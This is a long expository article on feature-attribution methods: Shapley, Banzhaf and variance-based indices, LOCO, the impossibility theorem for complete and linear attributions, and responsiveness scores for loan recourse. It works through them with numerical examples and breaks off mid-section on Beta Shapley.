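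For a function that never falls as an input rises, the signed and absolute indices are equal, but they still might not sum to the total. Function B from the first section equals 6 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, and there are different ways to extend it to intermediate values. If f = 6·min(x₁, x₂, x₃), each input affects the output only where it is the smallest, which is a third of the time, so each index is 2 and they sum to 6. If f = 6x₁x₂x₃, each index is 1.5 and they sum to 4.5. These indices are the Shapley and Banzhaf values of B, respectively. Grabisch and colleagues cite the general result that average variation gives the Shapley value for models built on the Choquet integral, of which the minimum is a simple case, and the Banzhaf value for models that extend the function by multiplication. Whether average variation adds up to the total therefore depends on how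 the function behaves between its extremes.

### Thermal comfort

Grabisch and colleagues apply their indices to a table of thermal discomfort scores. Humidity is 0, 50 or 100%, temperature is 23, 25 or 28°C, and air velocity is 0, 0.2 or 1 m/s. Discomfort is 2 when all three are at their lowest and 83 when they are at their highest. For comparison, the first column below shows how Shapley values computed from only the lowest and highest level of each attribute divide that rise of 81.

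| | Shapley, lowest to highest | Signed index | Absolute index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity | 31.2 | 188.17 | 188.17 |
| Temperature | −3.8 | 17.67 | 50.33 |
| Air velocity | 53.7 | 247.17 | 248.50 |

All three methods rank air velocity first and humidity second, but they differ on temperature. Its Shapley value is negative because, in strong wind, 28°C is less uncomfortable than 23°C. The signed index is positive because it also includes the intermediate settings, where warmth more often adds to discomfort. The absolute index is almost three times the signed one because warmth increases discomfort at some settings and reduces it at others.

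The researchers were slightly surprised that temperature ranked low. They explain this by its narrow range, 23 to 28°C, and limit their conclusion to that range. An index of variation depends on the range over which the analyst varies each input, just as an efficient attribution depends on its baseline.

### Axioms for the signed index

The indices in the comfort table sum to much more than 81 because the version for discrete levels adds up changes across the whole grid of settings. Four axioms determine it:

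- Linearity: the same condition as for the Shapley value.
- Invariance: if two functions have the same changes along an attribute, except that one has them a level later, the attribute has the same importance in both. (The last level wraps round to the first.)
- Symmetry: if a function is 1 at a single alternative and 0 elsewhere, all attributes at their highest level there have equal importance, and so do all attributes at their lowest level.
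- Normalisation: the indices sum to the total of u(x + 1) − u(x), where x + 1 raises every attribute by one level at once, and the total runs over every x from which this is possible.

Linearity and invariance together mean that only the difference between an attribute's highest and lowest levels counts, for each setting of the other attributes. The other two axioms then fix the weight of each setting:

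φᵢ = Σ over settings of the other attributes of [ (n − s − 1)! t! / (n + t − s)! ] × [ u(i highest) − u(i lowest) ]

Here s is the number of other attributes above their lowest level and t is the number at their highest. If every attribute has two levels, s equals t and the formula is the Shapley value.

Grabisch and colleagues also call their fourth axiom "efficiency", although its total differs from the classical one. They need a condition like this because the first three axioms do not determine the weights. In the comfort data, all three attributes can rise together from eight settings. The resulting changes sum to 453, and so do the three signed indices. In their 2017 paper, they imposed the condition only on functions with a single non-zero alternative and derived the general version from it.

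With this choice of scale, an input's index depends on how many levels the other inputs have. If each input in the earlier example has three levels, 0, ½ and 1, the absolute indices become 4 and 1, in the same ratio as 2 and 0.5. If the analyst then adds the levels ¼ and ¾ to x₂ only, the index for x₁ doubles to 8 while the index for x₂ stays at 1. The function has not changed, but x₁ now appears eight times as important as x₂ instead of four times, because the method adds up the effect of x₁ over more steps of x₂. The continuous averages avoid this problem if every input runs from 0 to 1.

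The researchers still use classical efficiency in part. Their second derivation divides the grid into its smallest cells, where each attribute rises by one level, and applies the usual Shapley axioms, including efficiency, inside each cell. The signed index is the sum of these local Shapley values. They therefore object to dividing the change across the whole range, where rises and falls can cancel.

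### What absolute and norm-based indices give up

The absolute index uses the same weights but applies them to the size of each one-level change. It cannot satisfy linearity, because the functions x₁ and −x₁ each have an absolute index of 1, but their sum is constant and has an index of 0. Grabisch and colleagues therefore require linearity only when functions that never decrease are combined with non-negative coefficients. They add an axiom that an attribute's importance depends only on the sizes of the changes it causes, along with invariance, symmetry and two conditions that set the scale.

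Because the absolute index is not linear, someone explaining an average of several models cannot average the models' absolute indices. The index also has no sign, so a designer can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower the temperature. Grabisch and colleagues suggest reporting both the absolute and signed indices. A high absolute index with a low signed one indicates that an attribute matters but its effect has no consistent direction.

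Adding up absolute changes is one of several ways, called norms, to measure the size of a list of changes. In the worked example, the average absolute rate of change for x₁ is 2, the root-mean-square rate is about 2.31 and the largest rate is 4. All three measures give x₂ an index of 0.5.

Four axioms characterise this norm-based family. The index is never negative, multiplying the function by a constant multiplies the index by the constant's absolute value, the index of a sum is at most the sum of the indices, and the index is zero only if the attribute never changes the output. The signed index violates the last axiom in the worked example, where it is zero for x₁ even though x₁ can change the output. The four axioms do not determine which norm to use, and the researchers say it would be difficult to settle this with calibration axioms. The analyst therefore has to decide whether one large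 change should count for more than several small ones.

### Dividing the variance

Engineers who study computer simulations often vary the inputs at random and measure how much of the output's variance comes from each one. The total variance is positive whenever the output varies, so an efficient rule can divide it among the inputs without increases and decreases cancelling out.

If x₁ and x₂ in the worked example vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the variance of the output is about 0.110. x₁ accounts for 81% of it and x₂ for 19%. These shares add up to the total variance and rank the inputs in the same order as the absolute indices. The zero for x₁ came from considering the difference between two particular points.

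When inputs interact, three common measures can disagree:

- The first-order Sobol index is Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f), the share of variance that input i explains alone.
- The total Sobol index is E[Var(f | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(f), the share that remains on average when every other input is known.
- The Shapley effect, which Art Owen proposed in 2014, is the Shapley value for v(S) = Var(E[f | x_S]) / Var(f).

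The first-order index is thus the marginal contribution to the empty set, and the total index is the leave-one-out effect.

Let f = x₁x₂, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The output also has variance 1. The expected output given x₁ alone is always 0, so both first-order indices are 0. The variance that remains once x₂ is known is x₂², which averages 1, so both total indices are 1. The Shapley effects are 0.5 each, the average of 0 and 1. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that, for independent inputs, a Shapley effect is an input's own Sobol index plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in.

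An engineer who can measure only one input needs the first-order index. Its value of zero for x₁ is right for that purpose, because measuring x₁ alone does not reduce the average uncertainty. An engineer who wants to fix an unimportant input at a constant value needs the total index. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* that the total index is zero exactly when a function of the other inputs can reproduce the output. The Shapley effects of 0.5 suit neither purpose, but of the three measures only they divide the variance into parts.

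### Correlated inputs

Correlation between inputs makes all three measures harder to interpret. In the model X₁ + X₂ from Il Idrissi and colleagues, Shapley gave 0.16 of the variance to X₃, which the model does not use but which has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁. Shapley averages each input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. X₃ contributes 0.32 of the variance in the half of the orders where it is added before X₁, and nothing in the rest.

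Proportional marginal effects, the efficient rule that gives X₃ zero, share the variance differently. A simple example is the model Y = X₁ with an unused input X₂, again with a correlation of 0.8. Knowing X₂ leaves 0.36 of the variance, so the total index of X₁ is 0.36. Knowing X₁ leaves none, so the total index of X₂ is 0. Neither index includes the other 0.64 of the variance. Shapley splits it equally, which gives X₁ 0.68 and X₂ 0.32. Proportional marginal effects split it in proportion to the total indices, 0.36 and 0, which gives X₁ all of the variance and X₂ none.

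Shapley values credit an unused input because they split shared information equally. Efficiency cannot be the cause, because both rules divide the full variance. Giving up efficiency also avoids the fault, but it has its own drawback. In the three-input example, the total Sobol indices are 0.18 for X₁, 0.5 for X₂ and 0 for X₃. The zero for X₃ is correct, but X₁ looks much less important than X₂, even though the model adds the two inputs with equal weight and they have equal variance.

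Herin and colleagues present their rule as a complement to Shapley effects. If an input has a positive Shapley effect but a proportional effect of zero, it is related to the output only through other inputs. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023), a study of organ doses from CT scans, also recommends using the two together.

The rules can disagree about inputs that the model does use. Herin and colleagues simulated a robot arm with four segments, whose lengths and angles were strongly correlated, and used both rules to divide the variance in the distance from its shoulder to its tip. Both ranked the first segment's length highest, with 35.4% under Shapley and 48% under proportional marginal effects. The third segment's length ranked fourth under Shapley, with 9%, and seventh under proportional marginal effects, with 4.2%. Herin and colleagues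 value the sharper ranking that proportional marginal effects gave, but the arm has no known correct ranking to check its accuracy against. They describe their testing as limited and call for harder cases.

### Leaving a feature out and refitting the model

Statisticians face the same problem when they measure a feature's importance in the process that generated their data. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) compares Shapley values with leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO. LOCO is the increase in expected squared error when an analyst refits the full model without feature j. For an ideal model, this is the total Sobol index before division by the variance. If the value function is explained variance, the Shapley value is a weighted average of such increases over all submodels.

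Verdinelli and Wasserman use four cases to show how correlation affects both measures. The version below has ten features, each with variance 1. The outcome depends on noise and either X₁ or the sum of the other nine features. The features are either independent or exact copies of each other.

| | LOCO for X₁ | Shapley for X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Only X₁ matters, features independent | 1 | 1 |
| Only X₁ matters, features identical | 0 | 0.1 |
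| Only the other nine matter, features independent | 0 | 0 |
| Only the other nine matter, features identical | 0 | 8.1 |

In the second case, LOCO is zero because any of the nine copies can replace X₁. Zero is correct for prediction, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the outcome doesn't depend on X₁. Shapley spreads the explained variance of 1 over ten features, so all of them look unimportant. In the last case, it spreads an explained variance of 81 in the same way and gives 8.1 to a feature with no role in the outcome. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values do not solve the problem of correlation, contrary to some claims in the literature.

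They also question efficiency itself, because they see no reason for importance to be additive when features interact. They ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. A LOCO value of 7.2 is the increase in error from dropping the feature. Their criticism goes slightly too far, because the Shapley value is a definite share of the explained variance. But it isn't the effect of any single action the analyst could take. An accurate Shapley estimate can also require refitting the model thousands of times, while LOCO needs only one extra model per feature.

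*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) makes the opposite criticism, counting LOCO's lack of efficiency as a weakness when features are dependent, especially when several are highly collinear. In the table's second case, for example, all ten LOCO values are zero although the features together explain a variance of 1. Efficiency can also fail when the inputs are independent. For the product x₁x₂ of two independent inputs, the LOCO values sum to 2, twice the variance.

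Verdinelli and Wasserman try to correct LOCO without restoring efficiency. Their normalised version divides LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model, this gives the square of the feature's coefficient. For the model X₁ + X₂ with the unused X₃, the values become 1, 1 and 0. These sum to the output's variance of 2 only because X₁ and X₂ are independent and each has variance 1. The correction is incomplete in nonlinear models, and with identical features it requires dividing zero by zero.

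A second version, decorrelated LOCO, estimates the value LOCO would have if the feature were independent of the others. It removes the effect of correlation but needs predictions for combinations of feature values that rarely or never occur. In one simulation, the outcome was 5W plus noise and another feature was close to 3W². When W is 2, that feature is near 12, but the method also needs predictions for W = 2 with the feature near 0. The data contained almost no such cases, and the method underestimated W's importance.

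Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend normalised LOCO as the simplest and most reliable choice, though they admit that no measure is perfect. It performed better than the Shapley value in most of their four simulations. Their recommendation is based on their view that importance should reflect how the outcome depends on a feature and ignore correlation, and they acknowledge that their axiom for linear models is debatable. They allow that Shapley values may be appropriate in computer experiments, where the user controls the distribution of the inputs.

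They also suggest removing correlated features as a group, starting with the feature of interest and adding those most correlated with it. In the second case above, removing X₁ and eight of its copies still does not raise the expected squared error, because one copy remains. Removing all ten raises it by 1.

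## Predicting what happens when one input is changed

A refused loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would have raised the score. Researchers call a change that would turn a refusal into an approval "recourse". The lender's developers may want to know whether the score responds to the applicant's postcode at all. If postcode merely happened to correlate with repayment in the training data, it is a spurious feature, and the developers would want to remove its influence. Both questions are about what the model would output for a slightly different input.

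A feature's attribution can fail to predict what happens when that feature is changed. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give a one-feature example in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The score is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 has the maximum score, 2, and the Shapley value of x is +2. Raising x to 2 would lower this person's score to 1, though they might conclude from the positive Shapley value that a higher x would raise it.

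In practice, people read more into attributions than is justified. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which many data scientists did not accurately understand what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. For the proof, a method is linear if, when f = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), it gives feature i the same attribution as it would if fᵢ were the whole model.

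The theorem concerns any test that uses the attribution to answer a yes-or-no question about the model near x. For recourse, the question might be whether a small increase in feature i raises the output. For spurious features, it is whether the output changes at all as feature i varies within a neighbourhood of x. Two numbers describe how good the test is:

- Sensitivity is the lowest probability that the test answers yes, among all models for which yes is correct.
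- Specificity is the lowest probability that it answers no, among all models for which no is correct.

A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the model and says yes with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, so random guessing always gives a sum of 1. The theorem states that for a complete and linear method,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

however cleverly the user interprets the numbers.

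The result needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near x does not determine its values further away. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, neural networks easily satisfy this. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the question is about.

### The proof with one feature

With a single feature, completeness leaves the method no choice. The one attribution has to equal the whole difference, f(x) − f(baseline). Take x = 1 and a baseline of 0, and consider four models that all output 5 at x = 1:

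| Slope near x = 1 | f(1) | f(0) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| +1 | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| −1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | 15 | −10 |

The first two models behave identically near x = 1, where a small increase in x raises the output, but their attributions are 0 and −10. The difference comes entirely from their outputs at 0. The first and third models have the same attribution, although a small increase in x changes their outputs in opposite directions.

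The bound follows from that second comparison. Both models have an attribution of 0, so a test based on the attribution outputs yes with the same probability p for both. The correct output is yes for the first model and no for the third, so sensitivity is at most p and specificity is at most 1 − p. The same bound applies to testing whether the model responds to x at all, if the slope of −1 is replaced with a flat stretch.

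With many features, this argument needs more than completeness, which fixes only the sum of the attributions. A method could report the true slope for income and assign the rest of the total to age. Its attributions would be complete, and we could use the one for income to answer the recourse question for small changes. Linearity rules this out. A rich class of models includes sums of one-feature functions, and for these a complete and linear method must give each feature fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(baselineᵢ). Each feature is then in the same position as x in the table.

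The ordinary linearity axiom from the first section isn't enough for this step, since the method that reports the slope for income satisfies it. That method breaks the null-player axiom because age can receive the remainder even if the model ignores age. SHAP (with a baseline that does not depend on the other features) and integrated gradients satisfy both axioms, so the argument applies to them.

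### How often the answer is wrong

The theorem describes the worst case, which may be uncommon, but an attribution with the wrong sign is easy to construct. For f(x) = 3x − 2x² with a baseline of 0, the attribution at x = 1 is +1, while the slope there is −1.

How often such errors occur depends on the family of models. If f = ax + bx², and a and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on 0, the attribution at x = 1 and the slope there have opposite signs only about 10% of the time. A figure for polynomials therefore can't be used to estimate the rate for a lender's neural network.

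Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on trained neural networks. They compared what each method's attributions implied about recourse and spurious features with the networks' actual behavior, and plotted the results as ROC curves. An ROC curve shows, for every possible threshold on the attribution, the share of true cases a test catches against the share of other cases it wrongly flags. Random guessing produces a diagonal line.

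SHAP and integrated gradients were often close to the diagonal. On images, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were too, although they do not have to satisfy completeness. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around the input. The image results are a reason not to treat the experiments as a test of complete methods against incomplete ones.

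The paper first appeared in December 2022 and reached its final version in January 2024, so its experiments provide little evidence about how attributions behave on more recent models. The theorem still holds for any class of models that meets the two assumptions.

### Completeness or a distant baseline

A complete method can succeed on the first model in the table if the baseline is 0.9 instead of 0 and the slope is +1 all the way between 0.9 and 1. The attribution is then 5 − 4.9 = 0.1, and dividing it by the change in x gives the correct slope of 1. The method still satisfies completeness, but the theorem no longer applies because the baseline lies inside the neighbourhood of interest.

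Giving up completeness while keeping the distant baseline doesn't help. Doubling every attribution from a complete method makes it incomplete without changing the information it carries. Less artificial rules have the same problem. In a sum of one-feature functions, feature i changes the output by fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(baselineᵢ), whichever other features are present. All its marginal contributions are equal, so its Banzhaf value and leave-one-out effect are the same as its Shapley value. Switching from Shapley to Banzhaf with the same baseline therefore doesn't avoid the impossibility.

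*Prospector Heads* (2024) nevertheless cites the theorem as a main motivation for its method, which attributes predictions to parts of an input, such as the tokens of a text, without requiring completeness or linearity. The method's token scores don't have to sum to a class prediction. The theorem's proof therefore doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't guarantee that it predicts the model's behaviour. *Prospector Heads* notes that the method can miss pairs of tokens that matter together if it looks at too small a neighbourhood around each token.

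Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and average 0. If two features have values 10 and 1, the output is 10 and each feature's Shapley value is 5. Yet raising the first feature by 1 adds 1 to the output, while raising the second by 1 adds 10. They attribute this lack of useful information in the Shapley values to a different axiom, additivity, which is part of what this article calls linearity.

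But the equal split doesn't depend on additivity. The average output is 0 when either feature is absent, so v is 0 for every set except the full one, and the two features are interchangeable in v. Symmetry then makes their attributions equal, and efficiency makes each one 5. Without efficiency they need not be 5 (leave-one-out gives 10 and 10), but they would still be equal. The value function no longer contains the information about which feature has more effect, so no symmetric rule for combining its values can recover it.

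The first assumption, about rich models, matters as much as the baseline. If the model is linear, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so anyone who knows that distance can recover the coefficient exactly. If the output never falls as a feature rises, the user knows the direction of any change in advance. The theorem covers users who cannot rule out any of the models in the table, and it does not estimate how well those users would do if the more unusual models were rare.

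An attribution can be useful even when its sensitivity and specificity sum to 1, the same as for guessing. Suppose a developer asks whether the model uses postcode anywhere, and the method satisfies the null-player axiom with a fixed baseline. A model that ignores postcode always gets a zero, so the specificity of this test is 1. Some models that use postcode also get a zero, so its sensitivity is 0. A zero is therefore inconclusive, but a non-zero attribution proves that the model uses postcode.

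### What the gradient can and cannot tell

The gradient doesn't depend on a distant baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it gives correct answers to these local questions when the change is small enough. How small the change must be depends on the model, and no single size works for all differentiable functions.

A bound on curvature makes this precise. Suppose the slope at x is g and changes by at most C per unit of x. If x rises by h, the output changes by gh, plus or minus at most Ch²/2. When g is positive, the output is therefore certain to rise if h is less than 2g/C. In the example from Kumar and colleagues, C is 2 and the slope at x = 0.9 is 0.2, so increases of less than 0.2 raise the score. An increase of exactly 0.2 leaves it at 1.99, and a larger increase lowers it. At x = 1 the slope is 0, which is compatible with a maximum, a minimum or a flat stretch.

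Users rarely know C for a neural network. Consider f(x) = x − 0.01 sin(1000(x − 1)), a straight line with tiny, rapid ripples. Its slope at x = 1 is −9, so the gradient predicts that raising x by 0.1 will lower the output by 0.9. The output actually rises by about 0.105. A complete attribution with a baseline of 0 is about 0.99, which gives the right direction and almost the right rate. When a function has a steady trend and noisy details, a distant baseline helps because the trend changes the output more than the noise does over that distance.

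Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, develop this contrast into a general theory. They imagine someone who already knows that the model belongs to a class F and has seen the prediction f(x₀). Some functions in F agree with that prediction, and a smaller set also has the same explanation at x₀. The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first. They measure complexity by how well the best function in a set can match random labels:

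Rₙ(F) = E[ sup over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

Here the n points xᵢ are random and each label σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The definition excludes explanations that are true but add nothing. For example, an explanation that only repeats the prediction is faithful to the model but leaves the set unchanged.

By this standard, gradients are uninformative over the class of all bounded differentiable functions. The proof takes the function that best matches the random labels and bends it in a tiny region around x₀ until its gradient there agrees with the explanation. The bend can avoid all n sample points, so the function still matches the labels as well as before. Knowing the gradient therefore does not reduce the complexity. The same argument works for straight lines with small ripples like the one above. Günther and colleagues also show that SHAP is uninformative over the class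 of all decision trees.

Both methods become informative for simpler classes of models, gradients when slopes and curvatures are small and SHAP when trees are shallow. A developer can also add information to the explanation, for instance by certifying that it holds throughout a region around x₀. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model with useful explanations of this kind at every data point must already be simple.

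This result supports the view that completeness is not the main problem, since the gradient is incomplete and fails too. It also qualifies the earlier theorem's support for the gradient, but the two results don't conflict, because informativeness is defined over the whole input space and the earlier theorem concerns only the immediate surroundings of x. Someone who only wants to know the effect of a very small change gets an exact answer from the gradient, even if it reveals nothing about the rest of the function. For such a local question, Günther and colleagues go too far in calling current explanations "meaningless" unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability.

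### Explaining loan refusals

Lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and many choose the reasons with SHAP or LIME. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested whether these reasons would help people obtain a loan. They trained several types of model on each of three public lending datasets and listed the four highest-scoring features for each person the model refused. They called a feature responsive if changing it alone, within limits such as keeping age fixed, could lead to an approval.

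For a logistic regression on the HELOC dataset, which has 5,842 people and 43 features, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no responsive feature. These figures overstate the methods' failures, because no permitted change could reverse the decision for 22.2% of the refused applicants, and another 36.8% had to change at least two features together. A list could therefore have included a responsive feature for at most 41.0% of them.

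The comparison below sets each method against that ceiling. All figures are percentages of the applicants refused by logistic regression.

| | HELOC | German | Give Me Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A responsive feature exists | 41.0 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| SHAP lists at least one | 22.7 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| LIME lists at least one | 7.3 | 8.3 | 34.5 |
| SHAP, changeable features only | 29.7 | 34.9 | 66.9 |
| LIME, changeable features only | 23.2 | 40.6 | 44.0 |

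Among applicants in the HELOC data who had a responsive feature, SHAP listed one for about 55% and LIME for about 18%. LIME doesn't satisfy completeness, so its worse result is further evidence that dropping completeness does not by itself solve the recourse problem. In the German data, only 9 of the 36 features are changeable, and SHAP never listed a responsive one until the researchers excluded the unchangeable ones. Much of its failure there therefore came from listing features that applicants cannot change.

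Cheon and colleagues cite the impossibility theorem as one explanation for such failures, but it can't explain these numbers. A logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the features through an increasing function, so raising a given feature always moves the output in the same direction. The proof uses models that can bend freely between baseline and input, which a logistic regression can't do. The attributions fail here because a feature can account for much of the gap between an applicant and the average and still be unable to move that applicant over the approval threshold.

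### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend turning the user's question into a specific test and running the model on the changed inputs. To find out whether an extra $5,000 of income would raise the score, a lender can rerun the model with the higher income. This takes one more evaluation and needs no attribution.

Cheon and colleagues apply the same idea to questions that don't specify the size of the change. Their responsiveness score for feature j is the share of permitted changes to j that lead to the desired outcome:

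μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = target | a is a permitted change to feature j )

In their illustration, the model refuses a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it. The scores need not add up to any particular total, and there would be no reason to want them to.

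Lists built from these scores contained only responsive features in every test. This was guaranteed, because the score measures exactly what the test checks. The more useful finding is how many people should receive no such list, because no change to a single feature would help them. A lender using the scores can identify these people, while SHAP gives everyone a list of reasons.

The scores leave out other information that an applicant needs. In a test with continuous features, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve this person if that figure fell below 50.4% or to between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not if it fell to 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get approval only by reducing that income by 581 or more. A single number per feature cannot express rules like these, whether or not the numbers satisfy efficiency.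 Such rules also suggest that a lender should fix the model before explaining it.

The number of queries needed depends on the question. When there are too many possible values to try, Cheon and colleagues sample 500 permitted changes for each feature. If 1% of the permitted changes would lead to approval, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The number of queries needed to try every combination grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Ten features with three possible values each have 59,049 combinations.

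Querying the model on every subset of features takes more computation than reading a ready-made attribution, but computing exact Shapley values also takes many evaluations. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and averaging the output over 20 baselines for each takes 20,480 evaluations. Approximating Shapley values takes fewer, as does querying the model if the user has a narrower question. For an image with thousands of pixels, neither exhaustive approach is feasible, and the user must decide which groups of pixels to change.

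Querying also requires access to the model, which the lender has but the applicant usually doesn't. Someone must also decide which changes are realistic. An applicant who waits for a longer account history also gets older, so a query that changes only the account history describes a person who cannot exist. Cheon and colleagues handle this by letting a change to one feature alter the features that depend on it, but this requires knowing the dependencies first.

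### Why this outcome and not that one?

Many requests for an explanation contain a comparison. Kumar and colleagues, drawing on research in the social sciences, argue that people typically ask "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is something that did not happen. An applicant might ask why a model rejected her when it accepted her neighbour.

We can use Shapley values to answer one question of this form: why the output is f(x) rather than the average output. Efficiency ensures that the values sum to the whole difference. Kumar and colleagues object that the average may be a poor comparison. If the model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and approves half of all applicants, the average is 0.5, which no applicant receives or expects.

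The lender can instead use the neighbour as the baseline. The Shapley values then divide the difference between the two applicants' outputs. But the applicant still can't learn from them what would happen if she had the neighbour's income and kept everything else. That is the leave-one-out effect with the neighbour as baseline, and it is only one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages. The lender can compute it with a single query. Price likewise had two figures in the purchasing example, its share of the increase in the bill and the larger saving from restoring the old price alone.

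Kumar and colleagues also doubt that averaging over many comparisons suits how people choose between causes. In an example they take from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows unusually long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because the wings would have been normal without it but would still have been long if either mutation had been missing. Kumar and colleagues argue that splitting the outcome among all three causes conflicts with this preference.

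The conflict is milder than they suggest. If v is 1 for long wings and 0 for normal ones, the Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, so the temperature still gets the largest share. The leave-one-out effects are 1, 0 and 0, which matches Lipton's answer. But leave-one-out effects miss redundant causes. Each mutation gets 0 here, even though removing both would return the wings to normal.

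## Ranking features or data points and choosing which to keep

Many people who use attributions need only their order. A lender that wants a shorter application form can drop the lowest-ranked questions, and a team with noisy training data can remove the lowest-ranked data points. Doubling every attribution breaks efficiency but leaves the order unchanged. For this reason, Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, consider the axiom not essential in machine learning.

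The doubling argument shows that a ranking can stay the same when the scores no longer satisfy efficiency. But efficiency can still affect the ranking, because together with the other Shapley axioms it determines how much weight each marginal contribution gets, and different weights can change the order of the features.

### How efficiency determines the weights

One way to calculate a semivalue for member i is to let every other member join a set independently with some probability q. The average change in v when i joins this random set is i's value for that q. The analyst can use a single q or average these values over a distribution of q.

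| Rule | Choice of q |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Always 1 |
| Banzhaf | Always 1/2 |
| Weighted Banzhaf | Always the same value, chosen by the analyst |
| Shapley | Every value from 0 to 1 equally likely |
| Beta Shapley | A beta distribution, which can favour low or high values |

Efficiency leaves only the Shapley row. Take the team function from the uniqueness proof, which is 1 when all t members of a team are present and 0 otherwise. A team member changes v only if the other t − 1 are already there, which happens with probability qᵗ⁻¹, so its value is the average of qᵗ⁻¹. Efficiency requires the t equal values to sum to 1:

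t × E[qᵗ⁻¹] = 1 for every t.

The averages of q, q² and q³ must therefore be 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and so on for higher powers. The uniform distribution is the only distribution between 0 and 1 with these averages. With a uniform q, the set that i joins is equally likely to have any size from 0 to n − 1, so Shapley gives every size the same total weight. Banzhaf values sum to 1 for t = 1 and t = 2, but to 3/4 for t = 3.

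This shortfall can change a ranking. Let v = 12x₁x₂x₃ + 3.5x₄, where xᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| Banzhaf | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Banzhaf, rescaled | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 4.34 | 15.5 |

For v = 12x₁x₂x₃ + 3.5x₄, x₄ has the lowest Shapley value and the highest Banzhaf value. Multiplying the Banzhaf values by 1.24 makes them efficient but leaves x₄ first. This rescaling breaks linearity because the multiplier depends on v. It would be 4/3 for 12x₁x₂x₃ alone and 1 for 3.5x₄ alone. Rescaling the two parts separately and adding the results gives the Shapley values, 4, 4, 4 and 3.5, which put x₄ last. Requiring efficiency and linearity together can therefore change the ranking as well as the scale.

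Kwon and Zou prove more generally that two semivalues are identical if they have the same sum for every value function. Choosing what a semivalue should sum to therefore also determines how it ranks features or data points.

### Inclusion and deletion curves

Researchers usually judge a ranking with two curves. For the inclusion curve, also called the insertion curve, they start with no features and add them from the highest-ranked to the lowest, recording v at each step. For the deletion curve, they start with all the features and remove the highest-ranked ones first. If higher scores mean a larger positive contribution, a good ranking makes the inclusion curve rise early and the deletion curve fall early. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, summarise each curve by its average height:

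Inclusion = (1/n) Σ v(top k features), Deletion = (1/n) Σ v(bottom k features), for k = 1 to n.

In the example, Shapley's order gives inclusion values of 0, 0, 12 and 15.5, with an average of 6.875. Banzhaf's order gives 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 15.5, with an average of 6.5. Shapley also does better on deletion, where lower is better, with 6.5 against Banzhaf's 6.875.

Here the Shapley value, which is efficient, ranks the features in the order that gives the better curves. For any function of the form a·x₁x₂x₃ + b·x₄ with positive a and b, putting the team of three first gives better curves when a is more than 3b. Each team member's Shapley value is a/3 and x₄'s is b, so Shapley also puts the team first when a is more than 3b. Banzhaf does so only when a is more than 4b.

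But someone who can keep only one or two features should still choose x₄, since two members of the team are worth nothing without the third. The average height of a curve combines every possible number of features, while someone keeping a fixed number cares only about the height at that number.

### Changing the weights

Kwon and Zou gave up equal weights because adding one data point to a large training set hardly changes the model's performance, and random variation can hide the change. They flipped 10% of the labels in datasets of 200 points and compared the average marginal contributions of mislabelled and correctly labelled points. The two groups differed clearly when the points were added to small sets. Once the sets had more than about 150 points, the confidence bands overlapped in every dataset.

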